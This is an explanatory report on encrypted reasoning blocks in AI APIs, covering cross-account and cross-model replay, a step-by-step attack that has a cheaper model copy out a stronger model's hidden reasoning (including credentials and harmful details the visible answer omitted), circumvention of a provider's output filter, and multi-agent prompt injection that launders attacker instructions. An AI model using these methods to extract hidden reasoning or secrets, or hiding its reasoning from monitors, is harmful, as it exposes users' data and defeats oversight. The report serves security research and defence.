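Even without that wording, replay creates a risk for companies that build on these APIs. If a chat website lets users insert structured data into the request it sends to the provider, a user could add a reasoning block from elsewhere and change how the website's model behaves. Green advises developers to filter what users submit.

### One key or many?

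Green inferred from the replays that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues came to the same view after their own tests. If each account had its own key and the server always used the requesting account's key, a block from one account would fail in another.

The replays don't prove that all accounts share one key, however. Panfilov and colleagues describe blocks with a header that can include a key identifier, depending on the provider. A server could hold thousands of keys and use that identifier to choose the right one for each block, so blocks would work in every account, just as they would with one key. The experiments do show that the server could find a working key and didn't refuse the block for coming from someone else.

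If the provider uses a single key and it leaks, a thief could decrypt every block issued under it, including blocks in old logs. Green was particularly concerned about customers with zero data retention. The provider keeps nothing for them, but one rarely changed key would still decrypt all the reasoning that they and everyone else have stored. Separate keys would limit the loss, but they wouldn't prevent replay if the server still decrypted anyone's block for anyone.

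Some of this portability was deliberate. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and it tells developers in its guide that blocks from one platform generally work on the others. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that the company treated it as a fault when blocks stopped working across platforms for some hours on 23 January 2026. However Anthropic manages its keys, all three platforms had to be able to open the same blocks.

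### Across sessions, users and models

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compatibility, according to how far a block can move and still work.

Cross-session compatibility lets a customer reuse a block from one of their own earlier sessions or put blocks in a different order. Software that trims or reorganises long conversations needs some of this flexibility. An attacker can use the same flexibility to build a false history from genuine parts, for example by adding a trace in which the model reasoned towards agreeing. The Context Compliance Attack does the same with visible text, but a trace may be more persuasive because the model treats it as its own thinking.

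Cross-user compatibility allows one customer to replay another customer's block. This might be useful when one person hands work over to another. Third-party attackers also depend on it, whether to extract hidden content from blocks in published logs or to plant a block for someone else to load.

Cross-model compatibility lets one model receive a block that another produced. A customer can therefore switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task, or the provider can redirect a request, without losing the reasoning so far. An attacker can also choose whichever compatible model is easiest to persuade, rather than having to persuade the one that wrote the trace.

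In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested the models of three providers and found all three kinds of compatibility at each of them:

| Provider | Did blocks work in other sessions? | Did they work in other accounts? | Did they work in other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | GPT-5.6 models could read older models' blocks, but the older models couldn't read theirs |
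| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, between all the Gemini models tested |

Anthropic was more permissive in this result than in Green's six weeks earlier. Green doesn't specify which Claude models he tried to combine. Panfilov and colleagues found that a block's effect depended on its position in the conversation, and that the positions that worked varied by model, so Green may have used a position where the block had no effect on his models. Anthropic may also have changed something in between.

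The result for OpenAI accounts is harder to explain, because OpenAI had been rejecting some blocks from other accounts earlier that year. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) develop LiteLLM, a program that distributes requests among AI services. On 24 February they reported that OpenAI returned an error when LiteLLM sent a follow-up request with a different organisation's API key. The stated reason was that the encrypted content's organisation identifier didn't match. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes getting the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key.

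So OpenAI could tell which organisation a block came from, and it sometimes rejected blocks from a different one. Yet Green's replays in May and the tests in July succeeded. The company may have applied the check only to some types of request, or dropped it because of complaints like these. Green's two accounts might have belonged to the same organisation, but that can't explain how Panfilov and colleagues opened blocks from strangers' published sessions.

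Developers were unsure of the rules too. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, another thread on the forum, someone asks whether a block from OpenAI's own API will also work through Microsoft's cloud or OpenRouter. One respondent offers a sample block for someone at another organisation to test, and adds that nobody has yet done so.

### What the providers now disclose

According to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had published a detailed description of its cryptography as of July 2026, so the account above of formats, headers and keys is inferred from error messages and successful replays. In its August 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers that the signature verified that Claude had generated the block. This was accurate but narrow, as it is roughly what a valid tag proves without context binding.

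Anthropic has since given much more detail in *Preserved thinking*, which explains that the company's API now checks whether a block has come back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Each block also records the one before it, so a client can't remove a block from the middle and keep the later ones. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop anyone from replaying reasoning under a different and possibly hostile set of instructions, which matches Green's experiments.

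Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only for the account that created them or a linked account. Anthropic also lists which of its newer models can read blocks from which others. Generally, a stronger model can read a weaker one's blocks, but not the reverse. The company describes what its server compares but doesn't disclose the cipher or the number of keys, and it tells developers not to interpret the encrypted field. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's and Google's designs still comes from experiments and error messages.

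The new check on earlier messages takes effect only when a request contains a reasoning block, so it falls short of the signed history that Russinovich and Salem proposed. Anthropic allows clients to remove all the reasoning blocks from a conversation and send back only the text, partly so that they can still shorten the conversation. A client that does this can also rewrite the earlier turns, including those labelled as the model's own, although Claude 4.6 and later models reject a request that ends with a half-written reply for the model to finish.

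## How did a weaker model reveal a stronger model's hidden reasoning?

When Matthew Green published *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* in May 2026, he could move a reasoning block into a new conversation but couldn't get the model there to write out its contents. Panfilov and colleagues got a model to do this in early July by replaying a block into a different model from the same company, which had weaker safeguards than the model that wrote the block. The method no longer worked by the time they published it on 10 August.

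A decoder model is one that can read another model's encrypted reasoning block and can be prompted by an attacker to write out the contents. The provider's server decrypts the block, so the decoder model does no decryption itself, despite its name.

### One block, from Opus 4.8 to Haiku 4.5

Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the attack with a small arithmetic problem and two Anthropic models, the powerful, expensive Claude Opus 4.8 and the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

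1. The attacker asks Opus 4.8 for the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. In its reasoning trace, the model tries one prime after another until it finds that the number is 1,627 × 5,003. It answers 5,003.
2. Anthropic's server encrypts the trace and returns it with the answer. The attacker now has a correct answer and 36,180 characters of unreadable text.
3. The attacker starts a new conversation with Haiku 4.5 and puts the block, unaltered, where Haiku's own earlier reasoning would go. The original question isn't needed.
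4. The server checks the block's tag, which is still valid, then decrypts the trace and adds it to Haiku's context.
5. The attacker asks Haiku to copy out its reasoning, and Haiku writes the search for the factors in its visible answer.

Haiku doesn't have to be good at mathematics to do this, because copying a proof takes much less ability than finding one. A company's cheapest model can therefore write out proofs that its most capable model found.

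### Why the strong model was the harder target

According to Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker could instead get Opus 4.8 to reveal its own reasoning, but would have to get past several protections. The provider has trained the model to refuse such requests, and may also run filters outside the model that reject suspicious requests or block replies that repeat part of the hidden trace. Smaller models are built to be fast and cheap, and often have fewer of these protections.

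Guarding the small model less closely would be reasonable if each model could read only its own blocks, since rivals have less to gain from a small model's reasoning. But once Haiku could read Opus's blocks, Opus's reasoning stayed hidden only if Haiku refused to reveal it. Opus received only an ordinary question, while the suspicious request went to Haiku, which the provider was probably watching less closely.

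The advantage of using a weaker model varied by company. With Haiku, one fixed request worked on the traces of every Claude model in the main test. OpenAI's decoder model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models and complied much less readily. Panfilov and colleagues had to vary the wording between blocks and make many attempts. OpenAI's API also rejected some replies that reproduced a long enough stretch of the original reasoning, until the researchers found a way around that check. OpenAI's safeguards therefore made the attack slower and more expensive but didn't prevent it. Panfilov and colleagues give no success rate for asking the strong models directly, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

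### Which models could read whose blocks

The attack needs a decoder model that accepts the strong model's blocks, so Panfilov and colleagues tried blocks from six models of each company in that company's other models. These were the results in July 2026:

| Model that wrote the block | Models that could read it | Models that couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
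| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 | All six Claude models | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 and the three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-5-mini |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini and the three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite or Robotics 1.6 | All six Gemini models | None |

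The three GPT-5.6 models could also read blocks from o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. Here, "read" means that the block affected what the receiving model wrote, even if it copied the block poorly. Luna, for example, copied traces from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its generation, more reliably than traces from GPT-5-mini.

For each company, the attackers picked the weakest model that could reveal the hidden reasoning. For Anthropic, this was Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's older and weaker models couldn't read GPT-5.6 reasoning blocks, so the attackers had to use a current model, which may partly explain why OpenAI's traces were harder to extract. For Google, they chose Gemini Robotics 1.6 because it could also read blocks from the older Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite didn't respond to those blocks.

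No other Claude model could read Fable 5's blocks, so replaying them to another model would not have helped an attacker, who would have had to extract the reasoning from Fable 5 itself. Panfilov and colleagues did not include Fable 5 in their test of how accurate the copies were. The exception for Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic could already restrict blocks by model and had left the older models' blocks unrestricted.

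### Did the decoder models copy the reasoning or make it up?

A decoder model generates its copy one token at a time, like any other reply, and can make mistakes. Haiku sometimes refused, repeated part of the request, or claimed there was no reasoning to copy. Panfilov and colleagues removed these failures with a keyword filter. Such a filter can't catch a copy that omits a paragraph or fills a gap with plausible text, and models asked for hidden text do sometimes invent it.

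The real traces were not available for comparison, but their lengths were. Providers charge for reasoning tokens, so their APIs report how many a model used even when the text is hidden. Panfilov and colleagues ran 17 models on 120 programming problems each, taken from the competition website Codeforces, and calculated a ratio for every trace:

r = tokens in the recovered text / reasoning tokens on the bill

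Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so Panfilov and colleagues sent each recovered text back as ordinary input to the model that had written the original and used that model's count. They report a median ratio of recovered to original length of 1.00 for all three companies. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length. The test capped generation at 12,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about longer traces.

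Equal length doesn't prove equal wording. If Haiku had written 1,637 instead of 1,627 in the factor problem, the length would probably have stayed the same. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) give a clearer example in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They trained a model to guess the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose real traces they could check. In one version, the guesses averaged 6,021 tokens and the real traces 6,131, a difference of less than 2%, but the guesses scored only 57 out of 100 for token overlap with the originals. Average lengths can agree even when the lengths of individual traces don't, so the trace-by-trace comparison is a harder test, but it still measures only length.

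Panfilov and colleagues also used length to choose the copies for OpenAI and Google, so a good match in length is partly automatic for those two companies. They generated up to 50 copies of each OpenAI trace and kept the one closest to the billed length. For Google, they generated up to 20, took the three closest and had another model merge them. They describe no such selection for Claude, where Haiku's copies were consistent from one attempt to the next and about as long as the originals. The Claude figures are the strongest of the three, because a model inventing its own solutions would be unlikely to match the original length on problem after problem.

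The content of the copies offers better evidence than their length:

- **Details from the task.** ClawBench is a benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs on websites for an invented person. Panfilov and colleagues decoded the reasoning from 75 public runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5. Most of the person's identity details, which are published with the benchmark, appeared in the copies from both. A decoder model that received only the block would be very unlikely to guess them. The password or session token appeared only in the copies from Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 may never have mentioned it in its reasoning.
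- **Agreement with the official summaries.** The provider's summary comes from a model that has read the real trace, so it is a partial check on the copy. Panfilov and colleagues compared the two for 18 Opus 4.8 traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In nine of the copies, the model gave the answer before working it out. Eight of the nine summaries did the same.
- **Style.** Copies of GPT-5's reasoning were often full of clipped, repetitive notes that were barely grammatical. This is not how Luna would normally answer a customer, and it resembles the OpenAI reasoning that Schoen and colleagues had described in 2025.

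Copies of real users' reasoning also contained credentials, some of which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

All this makes it very likely that the decoder models were copying real reasoning, but it doesn't establish that they copied every word. Panfilov and colleagues claim in their blog post that the attack recovers reasoning "verbatim", although they concede in their paper that they couldn't check every token without the originals. A rival company can still train on a copy with a few wrong words, but an attacker trying to steal a password needs every character to be right.

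The copies were also about five times as long as the summaries Anthropic gives customers, and they suggest that the summaries can mislead. On one AIME problem, the copied GPT-5.6 Sol trace counted 1,920 favourable cases out of 10,395 and simplified the fraction to 128/693. The official summary discussed how to format the answer and contained no mathematics. On another problem, Opus 4.8 tentatively recalled a wrong value, questioned it and then calculated the right one. The summary presented the wrong value as a result. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the summariser, which is plausible. An error in the copy could explain a small mismatch equally well, but probably not the absence of a whole calculation from the summary.

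### What 10,000 traces cost

Panfilov and colleagues estimate the cost of decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5, allowing 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each. Anthropic's price was $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens:

Input: 10,000 × 12,000 = 120 million tokens, at $1 per million = $120

Output: 10,000 × 12,000 = 120 million tokens, at $5 per million = $600

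Total: $720, or about 7 cents per trace

Output accounts for most of the cost because the decoder model has to write out the whole trace. The allowance of 12,000 tokens is generous, since the median trace in a separate set of 90 mathematics and programming problems was about 1,100 tokens for Opus 4.8 and 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,100 tokens each of input and output, the same calculation gives about $66.

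The estimate leaves out repeated attempts, which would matter more for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. It also leaves out the cost of producing the reasoning, which an attacker pays at Opus prices unless the blocks come from published logs. Developing the attack cost more than using it. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $30,000 on API credits for the whole project.

### Why a rival would pay for the reasoning

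The reasoning is valuable for distillation because the student model learns to predict the teacher's text token by token. If the training text contains only the question about 8,139,881 and the answer 5,003, the student can lower its error by memorising the answer, without seeing how to factorise another number. Including the trace means the student also has to predict steps that apply to other numbers: which primes to try, when to divide, and how to check that what remains is prime.

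A trace can also contain methods that are hard to learn through trial and error because the student would rarely find them by itself.

Panfilov and colleagues do not report training a student model on the traces they extracted. Their argument about commercial damage relies on other researchers' distillation experiments, including one that did not need replay.

### Guessing the reasoning without a replay

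Zhang and colleagues call their method trace inversion. It uses only what a paying customer can see, namely the answer and usually a summary of the reasoning, and it has three stages:

1. The attacker collects about 10,000 problems with full reasoning traces from a model that doesn't hide them, such as DeepSeek-R1. Another model shortens each trace into a summary in the style of the target's. The attacker then trains an inversion model to do the reverse and write a long trace from the question, the summary and the answer.
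2. The attacker sends another 10,000 problems to the target, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and gives its answers and summaries to the inversion model. The inversion model writes a plausible trace for each.
3. The attacker trains a student on the questions, the guessed traces and the target's answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 and on JEEBench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They also repeated the experiment with open traces from a much weaker model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was distilled from R1.

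| Training material for the student | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Guessed traces, from an inversion model trained on R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Guessed traces, from an inversion model trained on the weak model | 73.2% | 31.6% |

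The 7.6-point gain on MATH500 is over the student trained only on answers, and that training had lowered its score. The gain over the untrained student is 4.8 points.

R1 also accounted for much of the student's improvement. It is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, and a student trained on R1's own traces did almost as well on MATH500, and equally well on JEEBench, as one trained on the guessed traces. An attacker with R1 therefore had little need to steal from GPT-5.4 mini. The results with the weak model are better evidence of theft. Its own traces made the student worse while the guessed traces made it better, so the improvement must have come largely from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

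Training on the guessed traces from the R1 version didn't help the student on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where its score stayed at 28.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the traces' style of reasoning is better suited to mathematics. Using more queries raised the score on MATH500, which reached 80.8% with 15,000 queries. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28.

It is unclear whether real traces train a student model better than guessed ones. Zhang and colleagues could compare the two when the target was R1, whose real traces are public. With an inversion model trained on R1 itself, the student trained on guessed traces scored higher on MATH500 (74.4% against 72.2%), but the student trained on real traces scored higher on JEEBench (43.7% against 37.1%). Real reasoning includes dead ends and changes of mind, while the inversion model is given the answer and tends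 to write a cleaner path to it. That path may be easier to learn from, even if it differs from the target's actual reasoning.

So replay may give a distiller less of an advantage than its accuracy suggests. It gives a much greater advantage to an attacker who wants a particular secret, because a decoder model can copy a password or a withheld instruction from the trace, while an inversion model can't recover one that is missing from the answer and the summary. But trace inversion doesn't depend on a flaw in the API, so a competitor who collects enough answers can copy part of a model's ability even if the provider blocks every replay.

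### Did Kimi-K3 learn from Claude's reasoning?

Panfilov and colleagues also used their copies to look for signs of past distillation in Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions, started Kimi-K3's reasoning with the first 1% of the decoded Opus 4.8 trace, and let it finish the reasoning and answer. Its answers then shared more short phrases with Opus's, with the overlap score rising from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. The score barely changed for Inkling, another open model that served as the control. There was also no significant effect when Kimi-K3 and Inkling received the start of each other's reasoning, so continuing another model's work doesn't by itself explain the result. Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless warn that their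 analysis can't establish distillation, because they had few problems, imperfect copies of the traces, and no control over how outside companies ran the open models. They also found no practical sign that Kimi-K3 had memorised Opus's traces, since reproducing even 16 tokens in a row would have taken about ten billion attempts. Kimi-K3 might have picked up Claude's style from Claude's published answers. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reported that the research suggested Moonshot AI may have found a way to "steal" reasoning from leading US models. That goes further than the evidence, which doesn't show that Moonshot AI trained on Claude's hidden reasoning or that it replayed anyone's blocks to get it.

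## What did the replayed blocks expose about users and refused requests?

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained encrypted reasoning blocks. They replayed the blocks into decoder models, which produced 315,320 readable traces. They found private information in 1,028 of the traces (0.3%) and 328 of the sessions (4.9%).

The share of sessions is much higher because the average session had 47 blocks, and a session counted if any one of them contained a leak. The collection included sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but the results apparently don't cover Gemini. The paper lists 237,209 decoded blocks from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models, which add up to the full total.

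### How language models labelled the leaks

There were too many traces to label by hand, so language models did it. Haiku 4.5 read every trace, listed anything that looked sensitive, and categorised each item as a password, email address, file path and so on. It flagged 27,165 traces. Panfilov and colleagues wanted this step to miss as little as possible, so it also picked up many harmless items, such as placeholders and the names of settings without their values. A second model-based check, which decided which items were real, judged 6,950 of the flagged traces and kept 1,028. The paper's account of the process doesn't explain what happened to the other 20,215 flagged traces.

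The second check probably let through some items that weren't real secrets. It had to judge each value by its form and answer "real" when in doubt. A key with the right prefix and a random-looking body therefore counted even if the trace showed that someone had revoked it, so some of the counted keys may no longer have worked. The instructions also classed file paths as harmless, yet 281 different paths remain in the results, possibly because the check sometimes received several values together and had to accept the whole group if one of them was real.

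The labelling may also have missed some leaks. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several ways of detecting personal data in reasoning, from simple rules to language models acting as judges. No method was best in every case, and their failures depended on which model had written the trace and in what style. Haiku flagged 16% of the Claude traces but 6% of the GPT ones. People may have used the two companies' models for different work, or Haiku may have missed more in GPT's clipped notes. Panfilov and colleagues give no error rate for their labels. They deleted the recovered secrets after counting them, which protected the owners but makes the labels hard to check.

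### How the totals fit together

The paper reports several totals for this one scan. The abstract gives 367 personal items and 182 credentials. The main text gives 912 distinct items with benchmark sessions included and 704 from real user sessions. The appendix has finer categories, which add up as follows:

| Type of item | All sessions, including benchmarks | Real user sessions | Real user sessions, found only in the reasoning |
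|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers, such as file paths and web addresses | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The total of 912 excludes the "other" row and the total of 704 includes it, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both figures in the abstract include benchmark sessions, in which an agent often works for an invented person. Without those sessions, the number of personal items falls from 367 to 204. Removing them may also exclude a few real secrets, since people running a benchmark sometimes expose their own keys. The 1,028 traces and 328 sessions also come from the scan before Panfilov and colleagues removed the benchmarks, so the share of real users' sessions with a leak is unknown.

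File paths make up 279 of the 704 items from real sessions. A path can reveal a username or project name, but exposing one usually does much less harm than exposing a password. The most serious items are the 126 credentials: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private keys. The personal items include 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 email addresses. Some of these probably belong to people who had no part in the session. In one trace, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculates commissions on hair treatments next to what look like customers' names.

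Of the 704 items, 640 were also in the readable part of the log, where anyone could find them without replaying a block. The attack added the other 64, including 11 API keys, three access tokens and two passwords. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that users had removed some of these from the visible text before publishing, and that others came from the assistant's memory and never appeared in the chat. A few more may be copying errors, since an exact search of the visible chat would miss a key if a decoder model got one character wrong.

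Panfilov and colleagues argue that the small share of hidden items is not the main concern. Even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly, all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks.

### Why removing secrets from the visible text failed

Someone who cleans a log before publishing it usually searches for each secret and replaces it. Neither a manual search nor a secret-scanning program can find a secret in an encrypted block, because the text isn't readable. The user also can't remove only the part containing the secret, because they can't tell where it is and any change would make the block invalid.

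Asking the agent to remove secrets can create another copy of them. In one published session, a user asked GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, to prepare a repository for publication on GitHub. To work out what to remove, the model wrote out the API keys in its reasoning. Even if it then deleted every key from the files, the encrypted reasoning in the session log still contained them. Panfilov and colleagues repeatedly found that when users asked a model to anonymise or clean up a session, it went back over the history and restated the values it had to remove.

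A model can do the same while trying to protect the user. In another session, a user pasted an API key into the chat. Haiku 4.5 copied the key into its reasoning, along with a plan to warn the user and leave the key out of its reply.

Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, because people are more likely to let an agent handle sensitive data when they don't plan to publish the session. *Soei* (2026) offers some support for this from five months of one developer's logs. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 of the 45 sessions. They were in 1,326 records, of which only 44 were messages from a person and the rest were the agents' own messages and the commands they ran. The share of sessions with such strings isn't comparable with the 4.9% of public sessions, because the logs come from only one developer and a search for suspicious patterns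 finds false matches.

### Can users tell a model to keep secrets out of its reasoning?

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open models, whose traces anyone can read. Its lead author is Tommaso Green, not Matthew Green, the cryptographer who replayed blocks between accounts. Each model acted as an assistant for an invented person and had a profile listing 26 of that person's details, such as age, address and health conditions. During a task such as booking a restaurant, the model received a request for one of the details. Its instructions were to share only what the task needed and to write placeholders instead of real details in its reasoning.

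The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow the instruction to use placeholders. Real details appeared in 19% to 78% of their traces, depending on the model, while placeholders appeared in at most about 5%. Green and colleagues then examined how the leaks happened in 100 traces. In about three quarters of them, the model simply recalled the detail it was asked about. For example, when asked for the user's age, it wrote down the age before considering whether to share it.

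Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens. On average, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private details also rose, by about 12 points. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning led the models to reconsider whether to share anything, and that the models used the private details in doing so.

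An attacker could then extract those details. Green and colleagues used a simple prompt injection that asked the model to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one detail that they hadn't obtained by extracting the developer instructions. They also replaced the details in each trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. This made the answers about 3 points more private, but cut about 8 points from the share of appropriate details that the models provided.

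These rates can't be compared with the 0.3% from the public logs. Every question in the main test asked for a personal detail, which encouraged the model to recall it, whereas most steps in a coding session don't involve a secret. The test also used models from 2025 or earlier, but *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same weakness. Between 3% and 49% of complete replies from four model families contained protected information only in the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. One model, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, rarely leaked protected records in its answers but exposed them in half of its replies when the reasoning was included. The largest Gemma 4 model in the test exposed them in only 3%, so frequent leaks aren't inevitable.

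Another approach is to adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. *SALT* (2025) reduced leaks in the reasoning of three open models this way, and reports that output quality held up. This requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who uses Claude or GPT through an API can't do it.

### What people who have published logs should do

In their advice to users, Panfilov and colleagues recommend treating any log shared with its reasoning blocks as a possible disclosure of everything the model reasoned over. The publisher can't open the blocks to check, so the safe course is to assume the worst:

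- Replace every password, key and token that the agent had access to during the session, including any that the visible log doesn't show.
- Take down the log or remove its reasoning blocks. In the raw data, they are usually in fields with names such as "signature", "encrypted_content" or "thought_signature". Other people may already have copies, so this is no substitute for replacing the credentials.
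- Remove all reasoning blocks from any future log before sharing it, even if the readable text is clean.

The replay attack had stopped working by August 2026, but this doesn't help anyone whose blocks an attacker had already decoded. An old block also remains a risk until the provider retires the key that decrypts it. Users can replace stolen credentials, but they can't undo the exposure of a customer's name or home address.

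Secrets also remain elsewhere in an agent's files after the blocks are removed. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. When a developer approves a command and tells Claude Code not to ask again, it saves the whole command there, including any password. Secret scanners often miss these secrets because they look for known key formats, and a password in a command can look like an ordinary word. Apiiro also found secrets in published transcripts and memory files. Developers can avoid much of this exposure by keeping the agent's folders out of the repositories they share.

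Keeping a secret from reaching the model is safer still. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a program that runs on the user's computer and replaces keys, names and file paths before they enter the transcript. The substitutes have the same format, so the agent's commands can still work. The real values never enter the model's context, so the model can't repeat them in its reasoning, although the format and the surrounding text may still reveal something about them.

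### How a harmless answer can hide a harmful trace

Besides users' secrets, a trace can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Filters that check only the visible answer miss it, so an attacker who can decode the trace can ask a question that makes the model think about a dangerous subject, then read the reasoning.

In one demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues took a question about stealing cars from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, and reworded it for Claude Opus 4.8. The visible answer contained only advice to manufacturers on making cars harder to steal. The trace that Haiku 4.5 copied out included information about how thieves exploit particular weaknesses.

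The example shows that a trace can contain harmful details missing from the answer, but it is weak evidence about refused requests. The reworded question told Opus to think about the weaknesses and output only the advice to manufacturers, so Opus was following an instruction, not refusing a request. But the paper's abstract describes the attack as working even when the visible answer "safely rejects a malicious request". Panfilov and colleagues give no success rate and don't compare the result with asking Opus directly. The extract they publish is a brief list of weaknesses, so it can't show whether the method would produce usable instructions for something more dangerous, such as a weapon.

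Research on open models makes the wider claim more plausible. Green and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models such as DeepSeek-R1 often wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then gave safe answers. Those studies can't show how often Claude, GPT or Gemini models do the same. The attacker also has to get the decoder model to write the material in a visible answer. A filter could still block that answer, though none did in the demonstration.

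Providers could penalise harmful content in the traces during training, but this could undermine their monitoring of traces for signs that a model is cheating on a task or planning to deceive someone. A model can avoid the penalty by no longer thinking about the subject, or by thinking about it in words that the scoring system doesn't recognise. The second approach also hides the reasoning from anyone monitoring the trace. Panfilov and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) and Carroll and colleagues (2026) on this risk.

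They also see a benefit in letting a model consider harmful information without revealing it. Stricter training might remove that benefit, since a model may need to think through what is dangerous about a request to answer it safely. The same concern applies to private data, because the models in *Leaky Thoughts* disclosed less of it in their answers as they wrote more of it in their reasoning.

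## Can instructions pass from one model to another through shared context?

Reasoning blocks and other shared text can carry instructions into a session as well as secrets out of one. Many products now divide a job among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools, which coordinate by sending each other text. One model's output then becomes part of another model's context. If the software saves the output as a memory entry, it can also become part of the same model's context later. In both cases, the output brings along any instruction that an attacker has inserted into it.

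An instruction can pass from one model to another in a message between agents, in a memory entry or instruction file that the software loads, or in a resumed session that includes reasoning blocks.

### Why a model may follow a colleague more readily than a stranger

Suppose the online shop gives its assistant a helper, a second model that reads customers' emails and reports what they want. A stranger emails to ask for another customer's address, claiming to need it for a return. The helper might detect the trick, because the text is labelled as an outside email. If it doesn't, it might report that the customer needs the address on a certain order to complete a return. The assistant then receives an ordinary sentence from another part of the shop's own system, with no sign that the request came from a stranger.

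Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe this as laundering the attacker's request and compare it to the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can't simply tell the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, to ignore such reports. A system of agents is useful partly because the orchestrator changes the plan when another agent reports an error or a missing step.

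Text that a model appears to have written has a similar advantage, because the model tends to stay consistent with it, as in the Context Compliance Attack. Filters on incoming text may not help much, because they never inspect the messages that agents send each other, as Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*.

It is less clear how much more likely a model is to follow text because it comes from another agent. Paul and Nandy attacked a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Instructions succeeded in 31% of attempts when placed in messages between agents and in 43% when placed in tool results. These rates are probably near the worst case, because the researchers reworked failed attacks and reported results for the most vulnerable of three older models each time. The two kinds of attack also used different texts. Still, the results give no sign that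 a model is more likely to follow an instruction in another agent's message than one in a tool result.

An experiment in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) came closer to testing the effect of the sender. The researchers put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent wouldn't mistake it for the user's request. On its own, this lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Models may follow another agent's message mainly because they don't reliably separate instructions from information, whoever sent them. The sending agent may help the attack more by rewording it so that it no longer looks like an attack.

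### One social security number, three agents

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answered questions about a company's staff. It had an orchestrator, a database agent that looked up answers, and a notification agent that sent emails. The database had a public table, which included each employee's department, and a private table with social security numbers. If a user lacked permission to see the private table, the database agent couldn't read it or find out that it existed. An attacker without permission therefore couldn't get the numbers by questioning the assistant, and had to wait for someone with permission to use it.

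The number of an employee named Mark could leave the company as follows:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in a text field of the public table. The study assumes that this is possible, for example because the attacker is a junior employee or because the company's software stores customer complaints there.
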